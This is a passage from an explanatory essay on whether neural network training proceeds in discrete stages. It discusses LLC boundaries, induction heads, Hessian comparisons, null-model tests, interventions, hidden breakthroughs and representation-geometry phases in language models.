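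It also occurs at step 900 in the one-layer language model, when the unexplained fall in the LLC ends. The LLC apparently reverses direction at that boundary, whereas the boundary in the two-layer model depends on the tolerance and perhaps on log time. The behavioural evidence therefore strengthens the case for the two-layer model's boundary, which its LLC curve alone leaves in doubt. But the two models shared a tokenizer and training data, which could help explain why the timing was the same.

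For other stages, the evidence mostly shows that something changed during the stage, and is weaker evidence for where the stage starts and ends. In the regression model, an ability that grows from step 10,000 to step 30,000 fits inside LR2, but it would fit just as well if LR2 ended at step 35,000. The boundary at step 126,000 separates two parts of one spreading collapse. In the first version of the study, the weights of the final layers stayed near their initial values until about step 80,000 and mostly collapsed between then and step 126,000. Step 80,000 is one of the extra boundaries that appeared when Hoogland and colleagues relaxed the tolerance, and it matches the start of this change better than the main boundary at step 40,000 does.

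The heads in the induction mechanism started reading and writing the same internal information thousands of steps before the change was visible in the network's outputs or attention patterns. A researcher could therefore date the mechanism's start to around step 900 using this measure, or to a step in LM4 using the attention of the induction heads. Both dates are close to a boundary, so either would seem to confirm the stages.

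*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that behavioural and internal transitions need not happen together or be equally abrupt. An internal change can have little effect on a test score, and Hoogland and colleagues' list is not exhaustive, so LM5 and LR5 may contain changes they missed.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), for example, studied language models that were given an event's starting year and had to favour a later year for its end. The researchers replaced the model's internal representation of the starting year with one from a prompt that differed only in the year, then measured how its score changed. At step 1,000, the replacement raised the score by 0.08 in a model with 160 million parameters, 0.10 in one with 410 million and 0.32 in one with a billion. At the end of training, it lowered the score by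 about 0.7 in all three.

The models had therefore started to use the year in the opposite way. Early accuracy was below chance in the smallest and largest models, at 0.32 and 0.27, which was a hint of this reversal. The middle model's use of the year also reversed, but its early accuracy was 0.55, not below chance, so a search for behavioural changes could have missed it. These comparisons cover an early checkpoint and a finished model, so they don't show when the reversal happened or how suddenly.

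### Choosing measures after seeing the boundaries

A sceptic can object that a researcher who knows the boundaries will eventually find measurements that fit them. In the language model, an 8% window around one boundary covers about 2.6% of log time. If a researcher tries 20 unrelated measurements and looks at one feature of each, such as its lowest point, there is a 41% chance that at least one falls in the window by luck. If the researcher instead counts the start, steepest point and end of each curve, the chance rises to 79%.

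Hoogland and colleagues had less freedom than this. They chose the same kind of network as Catherine Olsson and colleagues so that they could compare results, and Olsson's group had already published the measures of induction heads and in-context learning in 2022. Earlier work had also found that induction heads form after a model learns bigrams. The order of the language model's stages was therefore partly predictable before anyone saw the LLC curve, but the exact timing was not, nor was the choice of which feature of each curve to compare with a boundary.

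Researchers could remove most of this freedom by fixing the test before training. They would write down a short list of measurements and a rule for dating each one. For example, they could date bigram learning by the lowest point of the bigram score, the use of positions by the first step where removing them raises the loss by 0.05, and each head by the step where its attention score reaches half its final value. They would also fix the smoothing, the time axis and the tolerance for the LLC.

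One person would then find the boundaries in new runs without seeing the other measurements, and someone else would date the events without seeing the boundaries. To judge the match, they could shift all the boundaries along the log-time axis by the same random amount, wrapping any that pass the end back to the start, and measure the average distance to the nearest event. After a thousand random shifts, the real boundaries should be closer to the events than at least 950 of the shifted sets. Shifting the boundaries together preserves the gaps between them, so the test doesn't reward a method just for placing many boundaries where many events occur close together.

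Runs with different data, vocabularies or learning rates would be more useful here than more seeds, because those changes should shift when the events occur. More seeds would not help much, because two events that each recur at about the same point in training will coincide in every run, even if they are unrelated.

### The comparison with curvature

Hoogland and colleagues also compared the LLC with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. For the regression model, they estimated the Hessian's trace (the sum of the curvatures in all directions) and its largest eigenvalues. According to the later version of the study, these statistics reveal only one of the four LLC boundaries.

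Both measures rose at the start of LR2, but the curvature began to fall at about step 20,000 while the LLC was still rising. Both then fell during the first part of LR3, until the curvature began to rise at about step 120,000, 5% before the boundary at step 126,000. If the curvature's two turning points were placed at random, the chance of at least one landing within 8% of a boundary would be 29% in ordinary time or 15% in log time, so this match is weak evidence.

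Even the count of one in four involves judgement, because there is no rule for what counts as a match. In the first version of their paper, Hoogland and colleagues described the same turning points, at about steps 20,000 and 120,000, but counted two of the four boundaries as visible. They also used the turn at step 20,000 to support an extra boundary at step 23,000.

Hoogland and colleagues attribute the disagreement to information the Hessian leaves out. The directions with the sharpest curvature dominate its trace and largest eigenvalues, and the Hessian doesn't distinguish a direction in which the loss rises as a fourth power from one that is completely flat, whereas the LLC does. On this reading, the LLC is the better measure and detects real stages that the curvature misses.

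On a sceptical reading, a second method, the Hessian, missed most of the boundaries. If agreement would have been evidence for them, disagreement must be some evidence against them. How strong that evidence is depends on how well the Hessian distinguishes real boundaries from false ones. If it flagged 80% of real boundaries and 10% of false ones, each miss would cut the odds that a boundary is real by a factor of 4.5. If it flagged 30% of real ones and 25% of false ones, neither a miss nor a match would change the odds much.

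The explanation based on the Hessian's limits is plausible, but if it is right, the match near step 126,000 is weak evidence of a real boundary. The LLC estimate also depends partly on how steep the loss is, because of the sampler's localisation. The curvature started rising just before the LLC's fall slowed, so it may have pushed the estimate up and helped to create the plateau. Applying both measures to deep linear networks with known stages would show how often each detects a real boundary and how often both are wrong in the same way.

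### Moving a boundary on purpose

Passive comparisons can't separate two events that always happen together, but an intervention can move one of them and test whether the boundary moves too. When Chen and colleagues discouraged BERT from attending to grammatical neighbours, the breaks they had found no longer clearly appeared. Agreement between curves could not have shown this effect. Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal link between the LLC and their networks' development to future work.

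*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that the timing of induction heads depends on batch size but not on model size. It also reports that Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) found a similar effect of batch size on the grammatical attention that Chen and colleagues studied. Researchers could therefore change the batch size, predict when the induction heads will form, and check whether the boundaries at steps 8,500 and 17,000 move by the predicted amount.

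Changing the batch size may speed up or slow down all of training, however, which would move every boundary together, including any that a method had imposed on a smooth curve. A better test is a change that should affect only some of the boundaries. If the training text contained almost no repeated passages, induction heads would have little use. The boundaries around LM4 should then weaken or disappear, while the one at step 900 should stay where it is, because bigrams don't depend on repetition. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the boundaries were artefacts of smoothing or of the length of the run.

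The boundary at step 900 can be tested by changing the vocabulary size. Hoogland and colleagues used a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, and they suspect that this made the plateau at that step more prominent, since each pair of tokens is rarer in a larger vocabulary. If bigram learning causes the plateau, training the same network with the usual vocabulary of 50,000 tokens should weaken it. If the plateau stayed at step 900 but the bigram score reached its lowest point at a different step, the match between them would look like a coincidence.

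For the regression model, the simplest intervention is to move the peak of the learning rate from step 250,000 to step 150,000. If the boundary at step 320,000 moved earlier and the collapse of the normalisation weights did not, the learning rate schedule would explain that boundary better than the collapse does. Replacing internal representations, as in *Copying Before Suppression*, could also date a change in how a network works without using the LLC, PCA or the loss curve. Researchers would have to repeat the replacement at many checkpoints and compare the step where its effect changes sign with the boundaries.

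## Can training be smooth as a whole and stepwise in its parts?

Training can be smooth as a whole and stepwise in its parts. The many-drop curve introduced earlier falls smoothly because its small drops overlap, and the loss of a network that learns thousands of things could fall smoothly for the same reason. Conversely, a network can change steadily inside while its loss stays flat and then drops. A boundary can therefore be real in one measurement and absent from another measurement of the same run, so "discovered" and "imposed" are not the only possible conclusions about it.

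### When do separate steps merge?

In a hypothetical training run of 10,000 steps, the loss falls by 3. The entire drop comes from S-shaped (logistic) transitions, each of which takes 500 steps to go from 10% to 90% complete.

If the loss falls in three transitions of 1.0 each, centred on steps 2,000, 5,000 and 8,000, its curve looks like a staircase. It falls by 0.98 between steps 4,500 and 5,500, but by only 0.0003 between steps 3,000 and 4,000. If the loss instead falls in 3,000 equally abrupt transitions of 0.001 each, at random times, its curve is close to a straight line, falling by about 0.30 in every 1,000 steps, give or take 0.02.

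Whether training looks smooth as a whole depends mostly on the gap between transitions relative to their duration. The table gives the slowest and fastest rates of fall, as percentages of the average rate, for a long series of equal, evenly spaced transitions.

| Gap divided by duration | Slowest rate | Fastest rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5% | 439% |
| 2 | 21% | 220% |
| 1 | 80% | 121% |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 100.5% |

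The steps disappear very quickly once the gap between transitions is shorter than a transition's duration. With only two transitions, the total has two separate steepest points if the transitions' midpoints are more than 0.6 durations apart, and one otherwise.

The fall is less even when transitions happen at random times, because some bunch together by chance. The standard deviation of the rate of fall is then about 0.86 times the average rate, multiplied by the square root of the gap-to-duration ratio. In the run with 3,000 transitions, that ratio is 1/150, so the standard deviation is 7% of the average. Reducing it to 1% would take about 7,300 transitions per duration. A sensitive method could place boundaries at the resulting bumps in the rate, and the bumps would recur in every run if the training data determined when each transition happened.

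In *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved that the total loss of a two-layer network can fall smoothly even when the network learns each of its many features abruptly. The features differ in strength, and the network makes almost no progress on each one until shortly before a particular time, then learns it rapidly. If the strength of feature p is proportional to 1/p, that time is roughly proportional to p, and the total loss follows a power law. Noise can also hide a small step, even when no other step overlaps it.

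The loss curve would look like a staircase early in training and look smooth later, although the network learns every feature in the same way. The second feature would take about twice as long to learn as the first, but the 101st would take only 1% longer than the 100th. The first feature would account for about 61% of the starting loss and the 100th for 0.006%.

### Are real loss curves built this way?

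Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for language models. They followed the loss on individual tokens and fitted each one with

loss at step t = final level + drop × [1 − σ(λ(t − τ))]

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, τ is the token's learning time and 1/λ sets the width of the drop. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had later ones. The distribution of learning times was enough to reproduce the shape of the total loss curve.

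This reconstruction is limited evidence for abrupt learning, because any formula flexible enough to follow each token's loss would also reproduce the total, and a logistic curve fitted to a slow decline still gives a learning time. Stronger evidence is that the same token's loss fell at a similar time, and with a similar shape, in three runs with different seeds. Comparing each logistic fit with an equally flexible gradual curve would directly test whether the learning was abrupt.

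Wang and colleagues also used learning times to choose training data. They gave more weight to texts with many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800, and the validation loss fell 11% faster. This result supports the measured learning times, but texts that improved gradually over the same steps might have helped just as much.

A separate experiment controlled the difficulty of the data by training a small transformer on arithmetic expressions of ten different lengths, with equal numbers of each. The model mastered the short ones first, and its total loss fell almost in a straight line instead of following a power law. The shape of the total loss curve therefore depended on the mix of difficulties, as the account based on learning times predicts.

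Other explanations of smooth loss curves don't require abrupt changes in the parts. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) attributes the power law to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, and finds that the losses of Pythia models fit this account. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), the loss in the simplest case is a sum over features that each follow a linear equation, so each feature's error shrinks fastest at the start, with no initial plateau. A smooth total loss is compatible with all of these accounts, so it can't show whether the parts are stepwise.

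In the same training run, some parts of what a network learns may develop in steps and others gradually. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used probes, which are classifiers trained to detect information in a network's internal activity. Accuracy rose from chance to its plateau within one 1,000-step interval for probes of sentiment and simple moral distinctions, but improved gradually for probes of syntax and of meanings spread over several words. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found that a language model's internal representations of numbers formed smoothly, although similar structures appear abruptly in networks trained on modular arithmetic.

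### Searching inside the loss

Kangaslahti and colleagues looked for breakthroughs that don't show up in the total loss. Their method, POLCA, measures the change in loss on each example and divides it among directions of movement in the network's parameters.

Suppose the parameters move 0.1 along direction A and 0.2 along direction B between two checkpoints. If one example's loss has a slope of −3 along A and +1 along B, the movement along A lowers the loss by 0.3 and the movement along B raises it by 0.2. The example's loss falls by only 0.1 overall, so its loss curve doesn't show the larger drop due to A.

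Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply at successive checkpoints. They added up the changes in each example's loss along each direction, with a correction for curvature, and called the result the projected loss. They then clustered examples whose projected losses changed in similar ways.

One experiment used a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clusters based on the ordinary loss separated the digits of the answer but not the skill of carrying. In the best of these clusters, 51% of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97% in the best POLCA cluster. The paper defines a hidden breakthrough as one that occurs after step 1,000, when the total loss had flattened. By that definition, 35.5% of the POLCA clusters had a hidden breakthrough, and none of the clusters based on ordinary loss did. In a language model trained on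 Wikipedia, POLCA found clusters for grammatical patterns such as appositives (phrases that rename the noun beside them).

The claim that these clusters contain breakthroughs needs a null model, most obviously because the search covers so many values. Up to 50 directions with about 2,640 tokens each give about 130,000 series, and measuring each one every 20 steps gives about 66 million values. If the noise were independent and normally distributed, about one of these values would be more than 5.5 standard deviations above the mean by chance.

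The noise here is partly shared, because every example's change along a direction depends on the same movement of the parameters. It could therefore make 150 tokens, the minimum cluster size, change together, which independent noise would not do. If an unlucky batch pushed the network a long way along one direction, many projected losses would jump at once. Examples with opposite slopes would jump in opposite directions, which could produce mirrored clusters. Kangaslahti and colleagues found such clusters in the language model. The grammatical difference between them suggests that the direction is meaningful, but it is not evidence that the change was unusually sudden.

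The definition of a hidden breakthrough is also a problem because it tests whether a bend is late, not whether it is sharp. It uses the sharpest-bend rule that Chen and colleagues applied to BERT. That rule returns a step for any series, and a cluster counts if the average of these steps is later than step 1,000. In pure noise of constant size over 10,000 steps, at least 91% of clusters would count.

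Before clustering, the method also discards every token whose projected loss rises over the run. This removed 47% of the tokens in the addition task and 53% in the language model. If the projected losses were just noise, the filter would also remove about half of them, and all the rest would end lower than they started.

Kangaslahti and colleagues made two comparisons that help somewhat. With random directions, only 3.1% of clusters had hidden breakthroughs, so dividing up the loss doesn't by itself produce late bends. When they shuffled the checkpoints before choosing the directions, the figure was 30.4%, close to the original. But shuffling changes only how the method chooses directions. The projected losses still come from the real run in its real order, and neither comparison tests the method on a run without breakthroughs.

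With random directions, few clusters had late bends, but the best cluster was still 90% carries. The method therefore seems to find real groups of related examples whether or not the network learned them abruptly.

A better null model would replace the movement along each direction with a smooth trend plus noise of the same size and correlation, and smooth the examples' slopes over time. The researcher would then repeat the discarding, clustering and search, and compare how much of each cluster's fall happens within 100 steps. A second training run with a different seed would be another check. If the same examples dropped together at about the same step, an unlucky batch could not explain the drop.

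### Steady progress behind a flat loss

A sudden drop in the loss can also come from a gradual internal change. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer to take a list of 16 numbers, copy the first, and then give the sum of each neighbouring pair, modulo 17. The loss stayed nearly flat for a long time before dropping suddenly.

The correct solution requires each output to attend only to the one or two numbers it depends on. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention going to these numbers rose gradually from nearly 0 to nearly 0.8. The share increased noticeably between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely changed.

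A steady change inside a network can produce a sudden improvement in its accuracy. Suppose, for example, that an internal quantity q rises steadily from 0 to 1 during training, and accuracy is q¹⁰. Accuracy is 0.1% when q is 0.5, 11% when q is 0.8 and 35% when q is 0.9. Most of the improvement comes at the end, although q never speeds up. A stage boundary placed there would be correct for accuracy but wrong for q.

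Gopalani and Hu could measure this progress because they already knew the solution. Their interventions show that the progress matters, which the measurement alone could not do because any measure of closeness to the final state will usually rise during training. Multiplying the attention to the correct numbers by 10 from the start shortened the plateau, and multiplying it by 0.2 or 0.5 lengthened it. When they gave the network its final attention weights at the start and trained the later layers, the plateau largely disappeared. Starting with the final weights of the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, did not have this effect.

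Even the plateau in the loss depends on which outputs the researcher includes in the average. The network learned to copy the first number early, so its accuracy on that output improved long before the average loss dropped.

### A reversal behind a falling loss

Training can also change direction in one measurement while the loss keeps falling. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, studied two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo. They ran 15,000 text sequences through each checkpoint and recorded the model's internal representation of the last token. They then calculated RankMe, the count of effective dimensions that Billa also used:

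RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. RankMe is 100 if 100 directions have equal shares, and close to 1 if one direction has almost all the variance.

The loss fell almost continuously, but RankMe fell, then rose two- to threefold, then fell again. Li and colleagues called these periods "warmup", "entropy-seeking" and "compression-seeking". A second measure, α-ReQ, which tracks how quickly the variance declines from one direction to the next, also reversed. Li and colleagues placed the phase boundaries where these curves change direction, and those points are the same in ordinary and log time.

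The pattern persisted with different numbers of samples, sequence lengths, datasets and layers, so it probably isn't sampling noise. It also appeared in models of different sizes, but the Pythia models aren't fully independent tests, because they all saw the same data in the same order with the same training settings. The first phase coincides with the rise in the learning rate, so the learning-rate schedule may partly determine when that phase ends. The number of phases also depends on how long training lasts, since Li and colleagues note possible further expansion and compression late in the training of the largest OLMo model they plotted.

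RankMe can reverse direction without any new process starting. Suppose the variance is 1 + t² along one direction and 2t along another, so that both grow smoothly from t = 0. RankMe rises from 1 to 2 at t = 1, where the variances are equal, then falls to about 1.6 by t = 10. Like the dip in the earlier two-decay example, this reversal comes from the changing balance between two continuous processes, but it doesn't depend on log time.

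Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a simple linear model that learned to sort inputs into classes under a fixed training rule. The model had fewer internal dimensions than classes, and it learned the common classes before the rare ones. When they made the classes equally common or gave the model enough dimensions, compression no longer occurred. These results suggest that both conditions help cause the reversal, though a linear model may not behave like a transformer.

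The phases also coincide with changes in what the language models could do. During expansion, their predictions increasingly matched the frequencies of short word sequences, and the match was closest near the end of that phase. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, came during compression. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of science questions, rose through both phases, so the SciQ scores alone would give little reason to place a boundary between them.

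In another of their experiments, keeping only the ten PCA directions with the most variance reduced a billion-parameter Pythia model's accuracy on SciQ from 84% to 23%, while removing those ten left it at 85%. The directions that dominate a PCA plot may therefore contain little of what the network needs for a task.

### Does this make every boundary arbitrary?

Whether a boundary appears in training depends on the measurement, the level of detail and the time scale. In the network that adds pairs of numbers, the average loss has a sharp boundary but the attention measure does not. When the outputs are examined separately, the first improves earlier than the average. Widely spaced checkpoints can also make a gradual change look sudden.

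Once researchers have fixed the measurement, the level of detail, the time scale and a null model, it is a matter of fact whether the change at a boundary is larger than the null model would produce. Choosing the measurement therefore doesn't let them put boundaries wherever they like. If they search among measurements for one that produces a boundary, the null model has to include that search, just as it includes the search for the boundary itself.

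This also allows a test of the stronger claim that training as a whole has stages. In the invented run with 3,000 random transitions, a 500-step stretch contains about 150 midpoints on average. If the transition times are independent, only about one run in a thousand should have 200 or more midpoints in any of its 20 separate stretches. Finding such a stretch would be good evidence that the parts were changing together, even if the total loss showed only a slight bend. If no stretch had an unusual number, the parts could still change abruptly, but there would be no evidence that their changes divided the whole run into stages.
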